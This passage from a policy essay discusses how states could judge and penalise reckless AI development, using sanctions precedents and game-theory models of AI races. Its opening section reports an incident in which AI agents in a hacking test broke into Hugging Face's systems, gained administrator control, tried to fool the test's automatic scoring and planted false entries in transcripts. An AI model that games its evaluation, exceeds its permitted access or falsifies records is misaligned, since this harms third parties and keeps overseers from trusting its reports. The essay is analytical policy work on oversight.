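| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
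| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and traced the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI made this public |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed terms for an outside inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about the attack by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The victim could therefore prove the harm quickly, but the evidence about carelessness was inside OpenAI. The June and early July alerts are public because OpenAI described them in its technical report. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

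METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best available example of an outside inquiry. Three researchers, one of them from the research group Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The report came out four weeks after the terms were agreed, whereas the Lytton inquiry reported more than a year after the invasion of Manchuria. A deadline of a month or two looks realistic when the developer cooperates.

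But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates covered and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that it removed nothing important without acknowledgement. The researchers could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had handled the incident, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A finding of recklessness would depend on the answers to those questions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editorial decisions. A body with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because it would not need an invitation.

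The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had planted false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, these were all small experiments. There was so much material that the researchers had AI read most of it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. In future cases, an AI system might falsify the evidence of its developer's negligence without any human asking it to.

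Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. In Common Dreams, the commentators Arnold and Llerena propose a federal investigator that could compel companies to hand over such material, modeled on the board that investigates American plane crashes. This would help the US government learn what its own companies had done, but foreign governments would still have to rely on what the US chose to share unless an agreement gave international inspectors similar powers.

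### Racing now in order to pause later

The hardest developer to judge would be one that raced for the sake of safety. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such a strategy in *Against SURA*, an essay from late 2026 that attacked the idea that worried companies should simply stop. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises the plan as follows:

1. safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others;
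2. just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves;
3. they put all their effort into making one system safe;
4. they release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

Alexander says in a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he would most like all governments to agree on a mutual pause. He supports the plan because he thinks such an agreement probably won't happen, and a careful winner would then be better than a careless one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with much of the essay but accepts this as its strongest point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for racing but first set out a technical argument for it. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them,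 so holding back might delay safety work too.

Vitalik Buterin replies that the plan amounts to racing, since every racer believes it is the good one. This is the objection that matters for a trigger, because a panel cannot see a company's intentions, and careful and careless racers do the same things during the first step.

States could apply a standard based on conduct without deciding whether Alexander or his critics are right. A company could speed up as long as it passed every inspection. If it skipped one to save a month, it would be reckless, whatever it planned to do with the month. A promise to pause later would not count in its favor, because inspectors can't check a promise, and this one is especially easy to put off. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence, and the moment "just before" superintelligence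 will be ambiguous. A company that sincerely intended to pause could name a measurable stopping point in advance and let outside evaluators announce when the company had reached it.

The last step of the plan is the most likely to break the standard. The company would release its system when a rival was about to catch up, even if the safety work was unfinished. It would probably argue that waiting would have been worse. If the panel accepted that defence, it would have to accept it from every racer, since each can point to another close behind. Rejecting it is hard on a company that is telling the truth, especially if the rival is a secret project that inspectors have failed to find, because the standard would then restrain only the developer that had let inspectors in. A strict rule is therefore fair only to the extent that states can detect hidden projects.

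Irving suggests an alternative that would be easier to judge, in which a company stops work on more capable models now, moves the staff to safety research and products, and starts again if nobody follows. Inspectors could confirm the pause while it was happening and require a new inspection before the company resumed.

### False accusations

Even a good test could flag more innocent developers than guilty ones, because most developers would presumably be innocent. Suppose that 2 out of 50 developers are reckless, and that a test catches 90% of reckless developers but wrongly flags 5% of careful ones. On average it would flag 1.8 guilty developers and 2.4 innocent ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false. If penalties required a second, independent test with the same error rates, the averages would fall to 1.62 guilty and 0.12 innocent, and about 93% of the findings would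 be correct. However, the chance of missing a reckless developer would rise from 10% to 19%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a first alarm should lead to an inspection and not straight to penalties. The two tests also have to be independent, which they would not be if, for example, they came from two intelligence agencies relying on the same informant.

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim came largely from a defector who had made it up. UN inspectors had not found such weapons, but the United States and its allies invaded in March. Later searches found no stockpiles. An accusation of reckless AI development could be just as dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about a rival's AI matters as much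 as what it can do, because fear of a coming breakthrough could lead them to attack first.

Companies could also profit from accusing competitors of recklessness. A company that got its strongest competitor declared reckless could take over that competitor's foreign customers, and even an inspection that found nothing might reveal useful secrets. Wagman, who attended a closed meeting at which leading AI developers called for a slowdown, thought they were sincere but considered it fair to ask whether their warnings also served their competitive interests. Governments with AI industries to protect would have the same incentive.

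Motives are a poor test of an accusation because they are often mixed. When the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, American exporters saw the ban as protection for European farmers, but many Europeans sincerely feared the hormones. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges set motive aside and found that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. A panel on AI could do the same by requiring accusers to name the rule that the developer broke and hand over their evidence, and by refusing to seat experts from countries whose companies would gain from the verdict. The EU's response to the ruling is less encouraging, since it kept the ban and put up with American tariffs.

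The Chemical Weapons Convention has safeguards against abusive accusations. Its executive council can stop a surprise inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but it must do so within twelve hours and by a three-quarters majority, so the accused state and a few allies cannot block one. If the council finds that a request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. No government has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether these safeguards would protect innocent states or have only helped to deter accusers.

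## Which spoils other states could withhold

If a panel found that the winner of an AI race had been reckless, other states would have to decide which spoils to withhold. Even if they all closed their borders to it, the winner would keep its military capability, its scientific discoveries and most of its domestic economic growth. It would lose its foreign customers, imported machinery and minerals, and the use of any money it had left abroad.

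The sorting is rough because some domestic gains depend on imports for a while. Chips wear out and go out of date, so a winner that can't make good ones will eventually need to import them. But an embargo can't take away knowledge the winner already has, such as how to build a weapon or cure a disease.

### What the winner needs from other countries

| Gain | How others would withhold it | Who could do so | What they would lose |
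|---|---|---|---|
| Export markets | Ban its products and online services | Large importers, above all the EU | Useful products, and their own sales if the winner retaliates |
| Chip-making equipment | Refuse export licences, spare parts and servicing | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States | Sales, and later the market itself if the buyer learns to make its own |
| Minerals | Refuse export licences | Mainly China | Sales, as buyers open other mines |
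| Foreign assets | Freeze them | Countries where the winner keeps its money | The trust of other foreign investors |
| Patent protection | Let local firms copy its inventions | Countries with capable manufacturers | Protection for their own patents abroad |
| Technical standards | Reject its designs in standards bodies | Members of those bodies | Compatibility with the leading product |
| Seats in institutions | Suspend it or vote against it | Other member states | Its money and a place to negotiate with it |

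Refusing trade works best when it hurts the target much more than the state that refuses. China could in theory threaten to refuse TSMC's chips, but a speaker on the podcast ChinaTalk called this a "very empty threat", because China would suffer more than TSMC.

Washington wants foreign customers for strategic reasons as well as for revenue. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents technology exports as the route to global American dominance. Governments can refuse an online service quickly if they are willing to do without it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. But Italians had been using chatbots for only a few months, and they would find it harder to give up a system that ran their hospitals.

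The Dutch government could refuse to license exports of ASML's chip-making machines. It would struggle to do this to the United States, because ASML's San Diego site makes key parts of the light source for its most advanced machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell those machines to China. China has responded by trying to replace them, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that it wanted its own AI supply chain long before the United States restricted chip sales. According to Tech Policy Press, Beijing is funding several alternatives to ASML's technology. TSMC remains far ahead of Chinese chipmakers, but people have repeatedly been too optimistic that export restrictions would keep the gap from narrowing. The restrictions have also hurt the countries imposing them. The Asia Society describes major collateral damage to American equipment makers.

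China has had more success with minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many electronics. In October 2025 it announced a licensing system for rare earth exports. The Wire China (2025) reported that the United States then delayed a large expansion of its own export controls. Under the truce described by The Japan Times (2025), China postponed its restrictions for a year and the United States shelved a threatened 100% tariff. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce.

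China changed American policy within weeks because it controlled an essential supply. This is the best recent evidence that other states could put pressure on an American winner, but only China could have done it, and China is the other country in the race. China's leverage may also fade if the winner can duplicate part of these supply chains. The Asia Society expects that to take many years and eventually hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a lot for most governments but might not be for the owner of a superintelligence.

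Patents differ from the other items in the table because refusing to protect them would give the refusing country more of the winner's products at a lower price. World Trade Organization rules require governments to grant patents to foreigners, but a government can license local firms to copy an invention without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. In March 2022 Russia set that fee at zero for owners from countries it considered unfriendly. A winner could protect itself by keeping its inventions secret. Competitors can't analyse and copy an AI model that never leaves the winner's own computers, as they can a pill.

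Technical standards and seats in international bodies matter less. If most of the world buys the winner's system, its designs become the standard even if a standards committee rejects them. The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in April 2022, but Russia kept its permanent seat on the Security Council, which other states cannot take away without Russia's consent. The United States and China have the same protection, though other states could still refuse to give either of them new authority.

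### Crimean goods, Saharan tomatoes and Russian reserves

Three months after Russia annexed Crimea, the EU banned imports from the peninsula unless they carried a Ukrainian certificate of origin. It later banned investment in Crimea and exports there of equipment for transport, telecommunications and energy, and stopped European cruise ships from calling at Crimean ports. Russia could still sell gas and steel to Europe. Crimea's economy is small, so the EU gave up very little, which is probably one reason it has found the ban easy to renew.

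Customs officers can check whether goods came from Crimea, but it would be much harder for them to check whether a superintelligence had designed those goods. For example, a factory in India might make a drug that an American AI system had invented, using machines the same system had improved. States would probably have to target the winning company and its subsidiaries, and accept that many of its ideas would reach their markets in other firms' products.

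The European Court of Justice has reached similar results without a sanctions law. In the 1994 case on fruit from Northern Cyprus, growers from the south sued because Britain accepted plant-health certificates from the north. The Court ruled against accepting the certificates, reasoning that an importing country must be able to rely on the officials who sign them and contact those officials if something is wrong, which it cannot do with an authority it doesn't recognise. The ruling did not ban the fruit itself. In 2000 the Court allowed some plants shipped through Turkey to enter with certificates issued there, but in 2003 it ruled this out for citrus fruit.

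This reasoning would fit AI better than the Crimean ban does. Trade in medicines, aircraft and medical devices depends on governments trusting one another's inspectors. If a winner had hidden its safety failures from inspectors, other states would have good reason to stop accepting its certificates for anything its AI had designed. They could say, often correctly, that they were protecting their own public.

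On Western Sahara, the Court ruled against the wishes of EU governments, which wanted to trade. It held in 2016 that the EU's trade agreement with Morocco did not cover the territory. The EU and Morocco then agreed to extend it there. The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, challenged the extension, and in October 2024 the Court struck it down because the people of Western Sahara had not consented. On the same day, it ruled that melons and tomatoes from the territory must be labelled "Western Sahara", not "Morocco". The Court let the tariff preferences continue for another twelve months. Just before that period ended, the EU and Morocco began applying a new agreement that preserved them.

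Independent courts could make a threat to withhold spoils more believable, because they can enforce it after governments have lost interest. But courts can only enforce existing law, and governments that want to trade with the winner can change that law.

Russia's reserves are the largest spoils that states have withheld in recent years. In February 2022 Western governments blocked Russian central-bank assets worth roughly €300 billion, according to Eyes on Europe's *Belgium’s frozen billions, still unspent four years later*. Russia still owns the assets but cannot use them. About €210 billion was in the EU. Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments, held about €185 billion, according to Balliauw's *The Euroclear Saga* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most of the assets began as government bonds, and that up to 90% of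 them had since matured into cash.

Euroclear invests this cash. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) reported that Russian assets frozen there, including private ones, reached a total of €200 billion in the first quarter of 2026, partly because Euroclear adds some of the income to the blocked account. Most of the proceeds go to the EU, which uses them to support Ukraine. The EU diplomatic service's *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026) reported that the payment on 3 August was the fifth and that the assets had produced €8 billion in windfall profits since 2022.

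Until December 2025, EU members had to renew the freeze on Russian assets unanimously every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it. The EU then made the freeze indefinite, to last until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. Fortune (2025) noted that this also kept the money out of any peace deal that Europeans had not approved. But EU leaders could not agree to use the assets to back a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that Russia would sue and that Belgium would have to pay, so the EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead.

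Belgium had reason to worry. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay about $250 billion in damages (The Moscow Times, *Russian Court Orders Euroclear to Pay Around $250Bln Over Frozen Assets*, 2026). Euroclear does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, but lawyers quoted by The Moscow Times (2026) in March expected that Russia could try to seize Euroclear's assets in countries such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan.

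Balliauw points out that the freeze was so large because Russia had misjudged how the West would respond. A threat of denial has to be public to deter anyone, but a racer that believed it would move its money out of reach first, leaving states less to freeze.

The United States would be a difficult target for an asset freeze. Foreigners own far more in the United States than Americans own abroad, so Washington could respond with a larger freeze. China is more exposed because it holds over $3 trillion in official reserves, much of it in dollars and euros.

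### Throttling China to get an agreement

States could also threaten to restrict trade during the race, to get an agreement before anyone wins. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) propose that the United States prepare to restrict trade with China and use that threat to get a deal that slows AI development in both countries.

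Their starting point is that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan comes close to asking for such an agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he combined the call for a slowdown with a request that Washington sell China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment and crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. China might prefer to keep racing in the hope of catching up. But if throttling meant that China would fall further behind by refusing to sign, a mutual limit might then look like the better choice. This works only if Beijing believes that Washington will throttle it if it refuses and will stop if it agrees.

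How much the threat could hurt depends heavily on China's own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, estimates the ratio of American to Chinese computing power under two American policies. The strict policy would enforce controls on chips, smuggling and remote access, while the permissive one would let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies.

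| American policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production disappoints | US lead in 2030 if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |
| Permissive | 5 times | 3 times |

If Chinese chip production disappoints, strict controls would more than triple the American lead, giving China a strong reason to bargain. If production succeeds, strict controls would only raise the lead from three times to five times, which China might well accept. Threatening to cut off chips also encourages China to spend more on making its own. The threat will probably be more effective in the next year or two than in 2030.

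Retaliation is the most practical objection. China can restrict minerals and magnets, and contributors to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argue that the country depends less on the American market than it once did. OODA Loop's *China controls trade chokepoints beyond rare earths. It’s squeezing them* describes how Beijing has since extended its export controls to other supplies that American industries need. Goujon and Reynolds expect that fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either policy. That fear has not prevented Washington from acting, however. Days before Trump flew to Shenzhen in November, the US government stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

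Throttling more than chips would also be expensive for the country doing it. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He favours restricting only selected technologies.

Beijing may see the offer as a trap. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's plan in the words that Stan's article uses as its title. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. They would see a limit on AI the same way, and a threat would confirm their suspicion even if the deal were fair.

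Other critics would keep trade out of safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that existential risks must not become bargaining chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical practices and leave export controls out of the talks. Such talks would be easier to arrange and useful for cybersecurity, but neither proposal explains why China would slow down, which is the problem Goldstein and Salib are trying to solve. Goldstein and Salib are not hawks either, having earlier proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that the two countries jointly back a single leading laboratory.

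Throttling is a tool for the leading country to use against the one behind, so it would do nothing about a reckless American winner. It would also apply to China no matter how carefully China built its AI. A threat of denial works only if other governments are willing to use similar measures against the leader too.

### Whether the winner would still need foreign trade

All these measures assume that the winner wants what other countries have. Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could become so much larger than the others that it stopped needing them in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls his conclusions speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth dramatically.

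His argument begins with a feedback loop. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $Y(t)$ is its output after $t$ years, and $k$ sets the speed. Suppose that $k$ is 0.1, and that one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. After four years the first has 10 and the second about 1.7. The leader began twice as large and is now six times as large, although both followed the same rule. (At five years the formula makes the leader's output infinite, so real limits would have to take over before then.)

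Trade changes this result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded freely among themselves and excluded it, they would grow faster than it did. The leader can win only if it or its bloc starts with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly lift the United States to about 70% of world output, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

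No country makes everything it needs, and the leader would have to rebuild whole industries if trade stopped. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover within two years. It might never need to go through with the break, because its trading partners would offer better terms to avoid one.

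Davidson sees the spread of technology to other countries as a more serious obstacle. Those countries can copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad. A German firm might use an American system to tell its factory workers how to build robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To outgrow the world, Washington would have to block many such sales against the wishes of its own companies. He concludes that the leader could probably succeed, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

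If other states refused to buy anything from a reckless winner, they would therefore also stop its technology from reaching them, which is much of what Washington is trying to do. They would do better to keep learning from the winner while refusing to enrich it. They could copy its products, hire its former engineers and insist that its companies manufacture locally.

A commenter on LessWrong thinks Davidson is too cautious in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, because copying would become much harder once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who now leak secrets or spy. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The commenter therefore accepts that an embargo could work, at least if it came early and was nearly complete. IAPS's *Crucial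 Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the opposing argument that a lead matters only if it grows large, since a rival whose AI stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its power.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) formally models the same problem, using a misaligned AI that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. The AI gains more by stealing if nobody responds. It buys the zinc if it expects a punishment for theft that would leave it worse off than buying, and it expects one only if humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. A state that had won the race would face a similar choice between cooperating and taking what it wanted. As it learned to make its own chips and magnets, an embargo would hurt it less, until it would gain more by taking than by cooperating.

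Other states could not embargo resources in space. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing energy and materials in space. On a Forethought podcast, he and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, so other governments could refuse to recognise such a claim, but they would have no way of getting there to contest it.

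### Cures and cheap energy

Medicines would be the hardest spoils to refuse. Even the embargo on Iraq in 1990 exempted medical supplies. Thirty-nine drug companies went to court in 1998 to stop South Africa from importing cheaper versions of their medicines during the AIDS epidemic, but they dropped the case in 2001 after a worldwide outcry. A government that kept a cancer cure from its citizens to punish a foreign company's safety record could expect similar anger.

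Yet governments have sometimes refused a better foreign medicine. China never approved the German-American mRNA vaccine against Covid for its general public, although two doses protected people better than two doses of China's own vaccines. In December 2022, as infections spread across the country, the government made an exception for German citizens in China. But China had its own vaccines, and its government controlled most of what the public heard about the difference. An elected government whose hospitals had no alternative would find it much harder to refuse.

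Energy may be easier to refuse. Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and less than a fifth by 2024. Governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and businesses from the higher prices. Russia cut off much of the gas itself, so European leaders didn't have to decide whether to give up that supply. Still, voters put up with expensive heating for a cause that most of them supported. They had watched the invasion of Ukraine on television, though, and would be much less moved by a skipped safety inspection.

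A sensible coalition would let the cures in but deny the winner the revenue. Under the UN's oil-for-food programme, which began operating in 1996, Iraq could sell oil, but buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. The money paid for food and medicine for Iraqis and compensation for victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein's government still collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. Buyers of a reckless winner's medicines could pay into a similar account, perhaps to compensate people its AI had harmed. Alternatively, governments could license local firms to copy the drugs.

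The winner might refuse to sell on those terms. Other states could get around the refusal by copying a pill, or a solar panel or reactor that engineers could take apart. Copying would not help with a service that ran on the winner's computers, such as a system that diagnosed patients or kept a power grid stable. Because the winner could switch such a service off, other states would need the winner's cooperation more than it needed theirs.

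## When the threat would change a racer's choice

Other states could take away only part of what a reckless winner gains, and a racer may doubt that they would do even that. A partial and uncertain penalty can still change a decision if the racer was already close to holding back. A simple model shows how close it would have to be.

### The racer's decision

Suppose that a government can either race, breaking the safety standard, or hold back and develop AI within the standard. It races if

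$$(1-d)\,p\,(1-cw)\,V - dD > R$$

where

- $d$ is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe;
- $p$ is the chance that the state wins if there is no catastrophe;
- $V$ is the value of the prize;
- $w$ is the share of the prize that other states can withhold, which depends on what the winner still needs from them;
- $c$ is the chance that they do withhold it, which depends on their proof and their resolve;
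- $D$ is what the state loses in a catastrophe;
- $R$ is the value of holding back.

Losing the race safely counts as zero. $R$ can be well above zero, because a state that follows the standard might still win and would then keep all the spoils.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let $d$ be 0.1, $p$ 0.6, $V$ and $D$ both 100, and $R$ 40. Without a threat, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, which is more than 40, so the state races. Suppose other states could withhold 30% of the prize, and the racer sees an even chance that they will. Then $cw$ is 0.15 and racing is worth only 35.9, so the state holds back, even though a winner could expect to keep 85% of the prize.

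The threat lowers the value of racing by only 8.1 points, from 44 to 35.9, so it changes the decision only if $R$, the value of restraint, lies between those two numbers. The example's $R$ was chosen to fall in that range. With a lower $R$, the state would race despite the threat, and with a higher one it would hold back even without the threat.

Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest expected penalty that works. The state holds back if

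$$cw \geq 1-\frac{R+dD}{(1-d)\,p\,V}$$

With these numbers the threshold is 1 − 50/54, or about 0.07. If other states can withhold 30% of the prize, the threat changes the racer's choice if the racer believes there is at least a one-in-four chance that they will.

### When a rival keeps racing

Holding back is worth less if the rival keeps racing, because the state that holds back then falls behind and may end up at the rival's mercy. Suppose this lowers $R$ from 40 to 20. Under the same threat racing is still worth 35.9, so the state races, and the threshold rises to 1 − 30/54, or about 0.44. Greater resolve would not be enough, because even a coalition that was certain to act could withhold only 0.3 of the prize. The coalition would have to find more to withhold or make restraint more attractive. Promising benefits worth 16 to a state that held back would raise $R$ to 36, and the original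 threat would again be just enough.

If the same numbers describe both rivals, the two thresholds divide the possible threats into three ranges:

| Expected penalty $cw$ | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Between 0.07 and 0.44 | Do what the other does |
| Above 0.44 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

(This keeps $p$ the same whether or not the rival races. In reality a state would probably have a better chance against a rival that had paused, which would make it more tempting to race alone.)

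Game theorists call the middle case a trust dilemma. Both states would rather hold back together, but neither wants to do so alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma even without any threat, because racing defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Such an advantage also requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. And if an American project meant to protect democracy succeeds, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of the country and end that democracy.

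In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

Racing is more tempting in the example above, so a state would need more confidence that its rival will hold back. Without a threat, even certainty is not enough. With $cw$ at 0.15, the state needs to be about 80% sure. If the coalition were certain to withhold its 30%, the figure would fall to about 39%. So a firmer threat can make up for weaker inspections, and vice versa.

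Recent accounts differ on which game the United States and China are playing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Wagman adds that this holds only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly address this condition in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

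Root (2026) is less hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once, in which they end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike a trust dilemma, a state gains by cheating on a rival that cooperates. A threat of denial would reduce that gain by making a reckless victory worth less, so it is more useful if Root's starting point is right than if Martin and Kelly are right.

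Roussel and colleagues' model has a similar pair of thresholds, measured by how bad a state thinks losing control of its AI would be. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, each would join a mutual pause if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the other raced, it would have to think losing control was 8.9 times as bad. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Even then, a state would have to fear losing control far more to pause alone than to join a mutual pause.

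### Punishing only the reckless winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of such a race, shows why denial has to depend on how the winner behaved. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does no harm. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the winner if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

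Suppose two teams have maximal enmity, capability also varies between 0 and 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls by half, both choose full safety. Adding more teams makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the model.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include sanctions, but they are easy to add. Suppose first that other states withheld part of the prize from any winner. With maximal enmity, the teams would take the same risks as before, because a safe victory, though worth less, would still be the only outcome worth having.

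Suppose states withhold part of the prize only if the winner fell short of full safety. If its rival is fully safe, a team can raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by cutting corners. An expected loss of about 8% of the prize is enough to remove that temptation. If the rival has already cut its safety to 0.5, the expected loss has to exceed 50% of the prize before a team would return to full safety on its own. These figures are close to 0.07 and 0.44 only by coincidence, but both models show the same pattern. It suggests that keeping careful states from cutting corners takes a much smaller threat than stopping a race that has begun.

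Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied sanctions directly. In their model, developers work either safely or unsafely over many rounds and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but it may end in a disaster that costs the developer everything it has gained. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the chance of disaster:

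- below about 33%, developers take the risk, and the group as a whole is better off for it;
- between about 33% and 78%, they take the risk although the group would do better if everyone were safe;
- above about 78%, they choose safety without any sanctions.

Strong sanctions on all unsafe work discourage it even where it would have been worth the risk. Han and colleagues therefore let developers pledge to be safe and punish only those that break the pledge. This reduces unsafe work when the risk is moderate without discouraging it when the risk is low. However, when punishment hurts the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledge and then cheat.

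This supports tying penalties to a clear standard, but the model fits superintelligence badly. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developers that took the risk, so it exaggerates how often unsafe work is good for everyone. Developers that never made the pledge also go unpunished. In a race between two great powers, either could escape the penalties by refusing to sign, so a threat of denial would have to apply to states that never accepted the standard. The model also relies on imitation over many rounds, which is a poor guide to a race that may happen only once.

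### The racer just behind

The state most likely to cut corners may be the one in second place. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and minus the level of enmity if it loses. Enmity is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

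A state that is far behind has little chance of winning, so it waits. If enmity is high, a state that is behind but still capable gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. The state may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. In their model, greater enmity never makes the race safer.

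A threat of denial has less effect on such a state, because it is less likely to win the prize that others would withhold. Suppose the state in the earlier example has only a 30% chance of winning. The same threat now lowers the value of racing by about 4 points instead of 8, from 17 to about 13. If restraint is worth only 10 to the state, because it expects the leader to dominate it, the state will race with or without the threat.

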